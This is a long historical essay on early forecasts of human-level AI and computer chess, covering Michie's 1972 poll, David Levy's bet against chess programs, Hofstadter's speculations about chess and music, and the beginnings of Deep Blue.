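Shannon, who had started the work on chess programs, was much less hopeful about human-level AI. In a panel discussion in 1961 he accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain. But he cautioned that a machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and that a programmer would have to describe the brain in every detail, which nobody could do. Recognising patterns and translating languages efficiently might therefore need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an identifiable function.

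The same panel included an argument about how far to trust the experts. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and admitted he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him that his general picture was almost completely false because it was based on the computers of the day. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce called these nice bets and asked "how long do we have to wait?", but he was not given a date.

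In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with many dry holes and a few gushers. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated nerve cells. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. That estimate has held up far better than Simon's or Minsky's, although it included no date that could have proved wrong. Muehlhauser thinks he would have taken Shannon's view seriously at the time, because Shannon's reputation was probably stronger than theirs.

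J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was more interested in the years before human-level AI. His paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) cites an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". This range was too wide to be a useful forecast of when the partnership would end. But he also predicted that during the partnership people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work, which describes the following decades well.

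McCarthy's best-known estimate, "five to 500 years", is nearly as wide. He was using the range by 1972, arguing that AI still needed fundamental discoveries. The earliest printed version that Muehlhauser found is from 1977, when McCarthy said the work called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The range is almost useless for predicting timing, but McCarthy's reason for it is informative, because nobody can plan when a discovery will happen.

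McCarthy had probably been less careful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and in 2006 McCarthy recalled that AI had turned out "harder than we thought". Minsky later claimed that around 1970 he had held the same view as McCarthy, with a range of four to 400 years, but this is hard to reconcile with what he had published in 1967.

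### The poll of 67 computer scientists

The statements of famous people do not show what their colleagues believed. For that the best evidence from the period is a poll taken in 1972, which Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published in Nature the next February. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, and they estimated when there would be a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Michie printed the answers as a graph. Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a table published the same year:

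| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | The period ended in 1992 without human-level AI |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | The period ended in 2022 without human-level AI |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Right so far |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the first group differently, reporting that almost everyone expected a wait of more than twenty years. The two accounts agree if most of the 27 per cent answered "20 years" and hardly anyone gave a shorter time, but the percentages alone do not show that.

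The first group was plainly wrong by 1992. In 2022, the second group's deadline, language models could write passable essays and computer code but could not do the full range of an ordinary adult's intellectual work. The third group, which was the largest, has not been proved wrong, but its members took less risk because their answer set no latest date.

The respondents did not say how confident they were, so a person who thought 1992 barely more likely than 2050 counts the same as one who was certain. Michie also did not explain how the 67 respondents were selected. They were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

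Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. He listed seven abilities that an intelligent system would need, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails and learning from experience, and said that each already existed in some experimental program. He thought primitive systems with all seven were not very far off, but wrote that how long it would then take to reach near-human performance was a separate topic.

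### How widely the optimism spread

Most early publications on AI contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than enthusiasts to write one, which would make the surviving forecasts more hopeful than the field was. The optimists were also a small circle. Good (1962) thanks Minsky and Michie as editorial consultants in *The Scientist Speculates*, the anthology that contains his guess of 1978. Agreement among people who advise one another is weak evidence that their dates are right.

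The famous forecasters were decades more optimistic than their colleagues, but most of their colleagues were too optimistic as well. The first two groups in the poll made up 59 per cent of the respondents, so a majority expected human-level AI by 2022. The poll was taken in 1972, after several disappointments in the field, and a poll taken in 1960 might well have produced earlier dates. Nobody took one, so there is no way to tell how typical Simon and Minsky were when they made their predictions.

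Many people expected too much partly because they misjudged which tasks were hard. Michie pointed out that a chess amateur can see how deep a grandmaster's play is, but everyone is a grandmaster at walking through a house or picking things up, so these tasks look easy. He thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than a trip to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked, and no programmer could provide for everything.

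Language raised the same problem. Michie repeated a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that discussed a simple world of blocks. In both sentences, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in the first because "they feared violence" and in the second because "they advocated revolution". Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second, but only because they know a good deal about politics. A program would need that knowledge too in order to translate the sentences, and according to Michie, the knowledge needed could extend to everything the writer knew.

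### The change of mood after 1973

In 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for such projects. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, included a section on past disappointments. After the survey's publication in 1973, the British government stopped supporting AI research in all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time.

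Researchers became more careful. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, and instead asked experts when particular products would reach the market. Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, found the MIT laboratory growing very fast when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not work on larger tasks.

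In some places, AI funding held up even as expectations fell. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Researchers turned from general problem solvers to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job, and the funding shifted with them. Michie had already described an early success, DENDRAL, which identified certain organic compounds better than chemists with doctorates. In the 1980s a system that worked out the parts for customers' computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. These systems did not require human-level AI, and few people still predicted when it would arrive. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all calculated from the growth of computing power.

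Growing excitement about expert systems in the early 1980s made older researchers, who remembered the 1960s, uneasy. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history". He said it had once exaggerated to win funds and now faced romantic expectations it could not meet. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott and other senior researchers warned against repeating that history and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

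## David Levy's bet that no program would beat him

In August 1968 David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish chess champion, bet two leading AI researchers that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet, which, unlike most forecasts of human-level AI in those years, had a clear test and money at stake.

### How the bet arose

Levy was teaching programming at Glasgow University and considering a doctorate on chess programs when Donald Michie invited him to a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there, Levy beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. As Levy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy thought this was "utter nonsense". A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early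 1960s, and he decided that McCarthy did not realise how much there was to chess.

Levy offered to bet £500, when his salary was £895 a year. Michie asked for half the bet, so he and McCarthy each stood to lose £250. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and wrote nothing down. At a later workshop, Papert said he would bet on five years. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and offered ten, and Papert bet £250. Edward Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, added another £250 in the early 1970s. Michie doubled his own share in about 1974, which brought the total to £1,250.

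ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says the researchers predicted in 1968 that a computer would beat the world champion. Levy's own accounts, in the oral history and in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), give a much more modest claim. In both, McCarthy says only that a program would beat Levy, who was a strong player but far below the world's best. Levy became an International Master, the title below grandmaster, in 1969.

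### What an even-money bet reveals

In an even-money bet both sides risk the same amount. If p is the probability that a program beats Levy by the deadline, his expected gain on £500 is

500(1 − p) − 500p = 500(1 − 2p)

Levy's expected gain is positive only if p, the probability that a program beats him, is below one half. His opponents' expected gain is the negative of his, so it is positive only if p is above one half. If both sides were betting to make money, then Levy thought a program would probably fail and his opponents thought one would probably succeed. McCarthy's remark alone could not have shown this, because people who have just lost a game of chess may make claims they would not bet money on.

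The bet does not show how far either side's estimate of p was from one half, since someone who put p at 0.45 would take the same side as someone who put it at 0.01. The size of Levy's stake gives a hint, though. At 0.45 he would have gained £50 on average, with a 45 per cent risk of losing more than half a year's pay, and few people would accept that. He said he had been absolutely certain of winning. A professor could spare £250 more easily, so the stakes on the other side are weaker evidence of confidence.

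Michie's second stake is more informative than his first, because by then he had watched the programs for six years. In 1973 he wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress in AI, yet about a year later he doubled his bet that a program would win by 1978. He may have been counting on his own work, since he also bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop.

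Levy could influence the result too, by studying the programs' mistakes. The bet therefore tested whether a program could beat a player who had years to prepare for it.

### Why brute force pulled ahead

In 1974 the strongest programs were Chess 4.0, from Northwestern University, and Kaissa, from the Soviet Union. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, put both at just above 1600 on the US rating scale, on which masters start at 2200. He put Chess 4.7, Northwestern's 1978 version, at about 1850, though the usual figure is about 2030. In 1983 Belle, designed by Ken Thompson at Bell Laboratories, reached 2203. Levy's figure for 1978 implies that the best programs improved steadily by about 60 or 70 points a year, while the usual figure implies that they gained more than 100 a year up to 1978 and only about 35 a year afterwards.

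David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the Northwestern program, began with selective search and changed to brute-force search in 1973. A rough calculation shows what they gained. Suppose a selective program keeps the 7 of 35 moves it judges most promising in each position, and the best move is among them 95 per cent of the time. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, it can search ten half-moves deep by checking about 34,000 lines, while a brute-force program checks about 86,000 lines to search only six. But the selective program finds the best line only if it keeps the right move at all ten steps, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The brute-force program discards no move that matters within its six half-moves.

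Faster computers helped brute-force programs more than selective ones, because brute-force programs could search deeper without any new risk of discarding the right move. When a selective program searched deeper, its filter had more chances to make a mistake, and a faster computer did not make the filter more accurate. The Northwestern program also ran on some of the fastest machines available, first a CDC 6600 and then computers from CDC's Cyber series.

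Slate and Atkin's program relied on efficient search as well as speed. It searched one half-move ahead, then two, then three, each time first trying the moves that had looked best in the previous search. That ordering brought alpha-beta pruning closer to its best case. The program also stored its results to avoid repeating work when a different order of moves led to the same position. Levy thought the improvement came mainly from programmers exchanging ideas at the annual tournaments.

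For most of the ten years, Levy had no serious challenger. In 1975 he played a group of programs at once, and according to Creative Computing (1977), only his game against Chess 4.4 seemed to concern him. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that a formal challenge match was pointless until 1977 because no program was good enough. In August 1977, Sports Illustrated's *Lets go big beige machine* still judged the best programs no match for masters.

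### The match in Toronto

The deciding match, scheduled for six games, began on 26 August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Chess 4.7 ran on a Cyber 176 in Minneapolis. Levy planned to avoid any trick that the program could find within a few moves, and otherwise to make quiet moves whose purpose would appear only further ahead than it could search.

Levy nearly lost the first game. The moves in Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* show that by move 18 the program had won a rook and two pawns for a knight and a bishop, which put it one pawn ahead by Shannon's piece values. Levy drew after 64 moves and then won the second and third games comfortably.

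With a safe lead, Levy played sharp, tactical chess in the fourth game to see what would happen. He chose an opening he knew to be unsound, and the program beat him. It was the first time a computer had beaten a master in a game at tournament speed. Levy remembered being crushed in a sharp position, but the moves suggest a slower defeat. The players exchanged queens on move eight, when the program was a pawn ahead, and the program didn't win until move 55. Levy returned to his slow strategy and won the fifth game, which made the score 3½–1½ and the sixth game unnecessary.

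Levy's score of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 147 points under the Elo formula. He estimated his own rating at around 2510 on the US scale, so he should have scored about 94 per cent, or 4.7 points out of five, against a program rated 2030. Five games are too few to establish a rating, and he lost one of them in an experiment, but the program did better than expected for its rating. Levy won his bet, but he admitted afterwards that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968.

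McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki had not paid by February 1979, according to a letter from Levy that Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy* reprints. McCarthy had been wrong about the method as well as the date. He wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force.

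### The forecast of 1973

Five years before the match, Levy had written that he would clearly win the bet and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and he thought a computer would be world champion only in science fiction. He based this on how little conceptual progress more than twenty years of work had brought.

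The ten-year extension was safe, since no program had beaten Levy in a match by August 1988. The prediction about the International Master title is hard to judge because the World Chess Federation gives its titles only to people. As a forecast of playing strength, it had failed by 1989. The prediction about the world champion failed in 1997.

Levy had changed his mind long before then. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints part of an interview he gave to Omni magazine in 1979. He said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer champion nonsense, but now he was certain there would be one. The best programs might examine two million positions before a move, while a master looked at perhaps fifty. He expected computers to become a hundred thousand or even a million times faster within a decade, and thought they would defeat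 the best players by "sheer force of computer power". His speed estimate was much too high, since even doubling every year would make computers only about a thousand times faster in ten years. But he was right that a machine would win by brute force. He regretted this because he thought a program that looked at a few moves intelligently would have meant more for AI.

### Later matches and the 1984 panel

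In 1979 Levy bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years. He won the bet in 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, the computer world champion. He remembered the score as 4–0, though he may have won one of the games by forfeit after a hardware fault. By then he could see that the programs were catching up, so he made no more bets. He offered $1,000 to whoever first beat him with a program, and Omni added $4,000.

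*Endgame*, from the Computer History Museum, reports that experts on a panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, which ran the annual American tournament for chess programs, still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Belle had become a master the year before, but its rating was almost 600 points below Bobby Fischer's 2780 at retirement. Doubt was reasonable for anyone who expected diminishing gains from brute force. Levy, writing that November, thought it only a matter of time before programs challenged world champions, and he predicted that one would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years. HiTech, a machine from Carnegie Mellon, did so in 1988.

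Michie arranged Levy's last match, against Deep Thought, whose builders later worked on Deep Blue. That March, The Spectator (1989) described Levy's method: he kept the position blocked and waited for the machine to drift into a strategically lost one. Levy lost all four games in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* reports that the bookmakers' odds had strongly favoured him, but Levy had predicted a 4–0 loss. He had not competed seriously for more than ten years, so the score exaggerates the difference between the machine and an International Master who was still competing regularly. Still, he thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. He reached a good position in the first game but lost because the program "could just see too much".

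### Slow ideas and fast improvement

Levy's 1973 explanation suggests why he was right about the ten years of his bet and wrong about the rest of the century. He saw few new ideas in computer chess and concluded that play would improve slowly. But programs could improve a great deal by using an old idea, brute-force search, on faster machines.

Levy made a similar mistake about the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of Chaos $100 that they could not get a computer to play it perfectly within a year, and he won because they had not managed to start. In 1977 he made much the same bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the programmers of Kaissa, and about a year later he lost and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch. A computer can solve this endgame by starting from positions whose result is known and working backwards, recording the result of every other position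 in a table. The table is large, because there are about 800 million ways to place the five pieces before excluding the illegal ones, but nobody has to teach the computer any strategy. When Thompson described such a method to Levy in the mid-1970s, Levy objected that the wins took too many moves. Thompson told him that the number of moves made no difference, because the computer would look up the answer.

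In 1973, Levy had the programs' results as evidence, as well as the lack of new ideas. Mac Hack had been playing in amateur tournaments since 1967, and six years later the best programs were still at amateur level, which gave him little reason to expect a champion. New ideas did matter, since Slate and Atkin's way of ordering moves made brute force much more efficient. But Levy was wrong to assume that a machine would need a new understanding of chess to become champion.

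Winning the bet may have made Levy slower to expect a computer champion. In 1986 he extended the trend in programs' ratings and predicted that one would beat the world champion in 1997, but when that year came he did not believe Deep Blue had improved enough to win. He later explained that he had spent many years hearing people predict faster progress than actually occurred.

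## Hofstadter's 1979 speculation about chess and general intelligence

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came out in 1979, the year after David Levy won his bet. The book is about how a mind can arise from parts that have no minds of their own, and it won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980. Near the end, Hofstadter lists ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI. He declines to call them answers and warns that his opinions might change as he learns more and the field develops.

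### What the book says

Hofstadter asks whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone, and answers "No" for programs that only play chess. He says there may be programs that can beat anyone, but "they will not be exclusively chess players"; they will be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Someone who asked such a program for a game might be told that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

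Hofstadter was therefore predicting that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player. He left open whether, and when, a machine with general intelligence would do so. The test of his speculation would be whether the first program to beat the best human players had general intelligence or could only play chess.

Some later summaries make the claim stronger. Announcing a symposium at which Hofstadter was to appear, UC Santa Cruz (1996) wrote that he had expected a computer champion to need full human intelligence and even consciousness. The passage on chess does not mention consciousness, though boredom would seem to require it.

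### Jumping out of the system

Hofstadter's reason is that real intelligence depends on a "total overview capacity", which he explains as a programmed ability to "jump out of the system" roughly as well as people can. The book introduces this idea with a puzzle about strings of letters. The solver starts with MI and may change it by four rules:

- add a U to a string that ends in I;
- double everything after the M;
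- replace III with U;
- delete UU.

The task is to produce MU. A program could apply the rules forever, printing MIU, MII, MIIII and so on, without detecting that it was getting nowhere. A person eventually stops and reasons about the rules themselves, which is the only way to show that MU is impossible. The number of I's starts at one, and the rules can only leave it unchanged, double it or reduce it by three, so it can never be a multiple of three. MU has no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so the rules cannot produce it.

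Applied to chess, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program that can beat every human player must have real intelligence.
2. Real intelligence requires the ability to step outside a system and take an overview of it, roughly as well as people can.
3. Nobody can confine this ability to one subject. A program that has it can also step outside chess and ask whether the game is worth playing.
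4. Therefore, a program that can beat everyone will have general intelligence and will not be only a chess player.

The second and third premises are close to Hofstadter's own words. He wrote that once a program has the overview capacity, "you can't contain the program". He did not state the first premise, but the argument is incomplete without it, because the other two are not about what it takes to win at chess.

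Hubert Dreyfus had relied on a similar premise in 1965, when he argued that strong play required something like a human player's sense of the whole board. Garry Kasparov did the same in 1989, when he said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays. Both concluded that computers would not reach the top of chess. Hofstadter regarded Dreyfus as an opponent, because Hofstadter thought that the brain is a physical object and that a computer could in principle do whatever it does. He therefore expected any machine that became champion to have a mind.

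### Eliot Hearst's evidence

Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and professor of psychology, had written about how human experts differ from chess programs. His evidence was that a strong player quickly recognises what kind of position is on the board, and that this suggests a strategy. Programs had no such concepts and relied on looking ahead. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the level of the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts, and Hofstadter found this persuasive.

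Memory experiments supported the first part of Hearst's case. Experimenters showed players a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage came from seeing familiar groups of pieces where beginners saw separate ones, not simply from having better memories.

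Hearst drew his conclusion about what any player must do from experiments on how people play, so he had to assume that nothing could replace pattern recognition at the highest level. Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*, 2023) that the final version of the book dated from 1975–77. The assumption was easier to make then because the best programs still played like good amateurs, but brute-force search was already improving them quickly. By 1979 Levy, who had once dismissed the idea of a computer champion, was certain that a computer would become champion through computing power.

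Hearst later gave search a larger role in his account of human play. In 2003 he and Christopher Chabris compared grandmasters' mistakes in slow and fast games. The grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes when they had less time to think, so recognising patterns at a glance was not enough even for them. This weakens Hearst's earlier contrast between people and programs, though a grandmaster still examines far fewer moves than a program does.

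### How far away Hofstadter thought human-level AI was

Hofstadter's speculation is about the kind of program that could beat everyone at chess. The evidence for his separate view of how long human-level AI would take is weaker, because the usual figures come from recollections decades later. According to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, he told her in 2014 that until recently he had thought human-level AI had no chance of arriving in his lifetime or even his children's. In 2023 he told Kim that he had expected it to take "hundreds of years" for computers to come anywhere near the human mind.

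These recollections are consistent with each other and with the book's view that computers would not write beautiful music soon. But both times Hofstadter was explaining how much recent progress had shocked him, which may have led him to remember his old view as more extreme than it was. He was also loose with dates in the 2023 interview, saying that the first systems to give him pause had appeared "maybe 20 years ago" and then naming Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov 26 years earlier. His figures are best read as "very far off".

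Together, the two views imply that a computer chess champion was also very far off, since it would require general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted that conclusion, but it did not show that Hofstadter was wrong about how long human-level AI would take, because Deep Blue was nothing like a human-level AI.

### The premise that failed

The first premise was false. Human masters may need an overview of the board to play as well as they do, but a machine can win without one. Deep Blue had no general intelligence and won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second.

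Search can stand in for overview because the two often lead to the same move. A master who sees that a king is badly defended expects an attack to succeed before working it out. A program with no concept of a badly defended king can still find the attack if it searches far enough ahead to reach the checkmate or the win of a piece. Search fails as a substitute when a move's benefit lies beyond the program's search depth and the evaluation function does not reflect it. Levy won in 1978 by playing for such benefits, but as machines got faster, human players had fewer of them to exploit.

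Kasparov described a good example in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. In the first game of his 1996 match with Deep Blue, the machine moved a pawn to where he could easily capture it. He saw no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back, but he sensed that it would probably do so and have the better position. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn, so it had not needed the judgement he would have used. A Washington Examiner article on the 1997 match also remarked that a machine that only calculated was not supposed to play as Deep Blue had.

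Deep Blue did not test the second and third premises, because it could only play chess. Language models that can both play chess and discuss poetry bear on those premises more directly.

### What Hofstadter said later

Hofstadter gave up the first premise more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. In a February 1996 article printed in The Spokesman-Review, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

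Hofstadter had narrowed what he meant by "thinking", one of the two responses to a chess machine that Shannon had foreseen in 1950. The New York Times also asked Herbert Simon, who gave the other response and called the machine intelligent, according to a post by Drew McDermott that Dubuque reprints in *The Beauty of Chess is Skin Deep*.

Hofstadter was right to conclude that winning at chess does not require general intelligence. Once a machine that did nothing else reached this level, his speculation left him only one alternative, which was to claim that the machine had general intelligence, and that was plainly untrue. His answer may still sound like an excuse, since he stopped counting chess as a sign of thought once a machine could play it. The change does give a reason to doubt his sense of which other activities require thought, and in the same article he ranked music and literature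 above chess because chess lacked their "deep emotional qualities". In a later essay he compared losing chess to computers with losing the calculation of digits of pi, which they had taken over decades before without harming anyone's dignity.

In a January 2007 interview, Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the world champion. This understates his mistake, since he had predicted that it would not. He still thought the program had no intelligence, but AI was progressing a little faster than he had expected. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he was again dismissive. He said that Deep Blue played very good chess, but "so what?", because its play did not show how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

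Hofstadter made his plainest admission in May 2014, when he told a meeting of about twenty Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. According to Mitchell, who was there, the rapid improvement of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt his view that human-level AI was far off.

By 2023 that doubt had become alarm. Hofstadter told Kim that Deep Blue's victory was the first of several events that had overturned his beliefs, followed by programs that played Go, translated, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote the book. In 1996 he had concluded from Deep Blue only that chess was shallower than he had thought. Since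 then, programs had succeeded at so many other activities that he could no longer explain each loss by saying that the activity had never needed much thought.

### Ernest Davis's partial defence

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, but Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2, according to Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, revisited Hofstadter's speculation after the match in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Despite Deep Blue's loss, Davis judged that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, because a program built on the narrowest principles could already beat almost anyone.

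He pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer basic questions even about chess, such as what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. A person can see at once that it can't, because every diagonal move keeps the bishop on the same colour. Like Hofstadter's letter puzzle, the bishop question requires thinking about the rules instead of just applying them, which Deep Blue could not do even though it moved its bishops superbly.

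Yet Davis also thought the match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. In Davis's view, Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, work out Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. Cope (1999) similarly wrote in *Facing the Music* that unfamiliar situations had confused the program.

The 1997 match removed this support. Kasparov lost to an improved Deep Blue fifteen months later, with his power of abstraction intact. Similarly, Levy's method of exploiting the programs' weaknesses had worked in 1978 but failed against Deep Thought in 1989. The ability to step outside the game helped against a program with exploitable weaknesses but was less useful against a stronger one. Kasparov may also have won in 1996 simply because he was still the better player.

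Davis had allowed for this outcome. He wrote that even if a later program overcame the human ability to abstract within a chess match, a reasoner that can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one that cannot. The 1997 result is consistent with that claim, but any result would have been, so neither match is evidence for it. Deep Blue's history does give it some support, since the engineers who examined the program after its defeat and improved it were using their ability to abstract. Davis argued only that the overview capacity is valuable, whereas Hofstadter had said that a program must have it to beat everyone at chess.

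### Music and David Cope's program

Another of the ten questions is whether a computer program will ever write beautiful music. Hofstadter's answer was yes, but not soon. He thought a program would first need emotions as complex as ours, because music expresses emotion. Until then, programs could produce "forgeries", which would imitate the surface of earlier music. He scorned the idea that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon turn out pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written, calling it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He later told Mitchell that he would have staked his life on this speculation.

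Hofstadter assumed that a machine could match the best human work only if it had the capacity people use to produce it, which he took to be overview in chess and feeling in music.

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had been working since 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. One of his books included a mazurka that EMI had composed in Chopin's style. Hofstadter found it in the spring of 1995 and played it on his piano. He knew Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas very well and was sure nobody could fool him. Hofstadter writes in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that the piece had a few small flaws but seemed to express something. He might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it. He was "truly shaken" and telephoned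 Cope to learn more.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter explained that EMI cut a composer's works into fragments and reassembled them into a new piece. Each voice had to move from note to note much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to appear in a similar place in the new piece to where it had appeared in the original. He compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which neighbouring pieces must fit together and the picture must also make sense. He admitted that if he had only read about the method and never heard the music, he would have paid it little or no attention.

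Hofstadter then lectured on EMI around North America and asked his audiences to tell its pieces from real ones. When he played a handful of short pieces, including at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI in Bach's style, about two-thirds of the audience usually identified the genuine Bach. Those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and vice versa.

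These votes show that trained musicians could mistake EMI's work for a great composer's, but not how often they would. The votes were informal, and people are more likely to retell a result like Eastman's than an ordinary one. Hofstadter and Cope discussed the program in public at Santa Cruz in May 1996, and Stanford University announced a symposium for November 1997 with EMI as one of two main subjects. *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, in Pacific Standard, reports that Cope eventually retired the program.

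It is less clear whether EMI refuted the speculation than whether chess programs did, because no match can settle whether music is beautiful. Hofstadter had allowed for forgeries, and EMI imitated the styles of earlier composers, so it did not meet his requirement of a new kind of beauty. But he had expected forgeries to be shallow, and he found that EMI's music was not "emotionally empty". Because EMI had no feelings, its music gave him good reason to doubt that a program needs them to write music that moves people.

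Hofstadter could not settle the question. He feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had believed. He had fairly easily accepted this about chess, but he could not accept it about music, because he had always heard music as a message from one soul to another.

### Whether a thinking computer would add fast

Hofstadter also asked whether a thinking computer could add fast, and answered "Perhaps not". A person's neurons do an enormous amount of processing, but nobody can load the prices from a grocery bill into them and read off the total. He expected an intelligent program to have the same limitation. It would think about numbers as concepts, each with many associations, and would have no direct access to the fast arithmetic of the machine it ran on. Its builders could give it a calculator, but it would have to use it as a person does.

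This speculation has held up best of the three. Early versions of ChatGPT ran on hardware that could do trillions of additions a second, yet they made arithmetic mistakes that a pocket calculator would not. Kim reports Hofstadter's own example, in which ChatGPT claimed to prove that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. Developers have since let such systems run calculators and other ordinary programs, much as Hofstadter suggested. He had said only "perhaps", however, and later models have become far better at mathematics.

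Hofstadter reasoned that an intelligent program would add more slowly than a simple calculator. By the same reasoning, it might also play chess worse than a program that only searched. He regarded addition as mechanical and chess as a matter of thought, so he did not draw that conclusion.

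## Deep Blue and the forecasts that followed the rating trend

Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. While its builders worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s, several people forecast when a machine would beat the world chess champion. They could draw on a record of how the programs' ratings had risen, which Simon and Newell did not have in 1957.

### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

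In June 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student, concluded that the circuits for generating chess moves would fit on a single chip. His chip was ten times as fast as the 64 chips that did the same job in HiTech, his university's other chess machine. He and three fellow students used it in a machine called ChipTest and then in Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that Deep Thought had a US rating of 2552 by the summer of 1990, which put it in the bottom half of the grandmaster range.

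Deep Thought searched some lines more deeply than others. Hsu had noticed two rival programs enter a series of forced moves when neither had searched far enough to see which would come out ahead. His remedy, the singular extension, makes the program search further wherever a player has only one good reply. A player about to lose a trapped bishop, for example, has fewer and fewer good replies, so the program searches further in lines where something important is about to happen. In one game, this let Deep Thought announce a forced checkmate within 19 moves.

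The students also avoided setting the evaluation function's roughly 120 adjustable numbers by hand. They collected 900 games between masters and had a program adjust the numbers until the machine's preferred moves matched the masters' as closely as possible. They thought the result was about as good as the hand-made functions of HiTech and Cray Blitz, but not as good as those in the best commercial programs.

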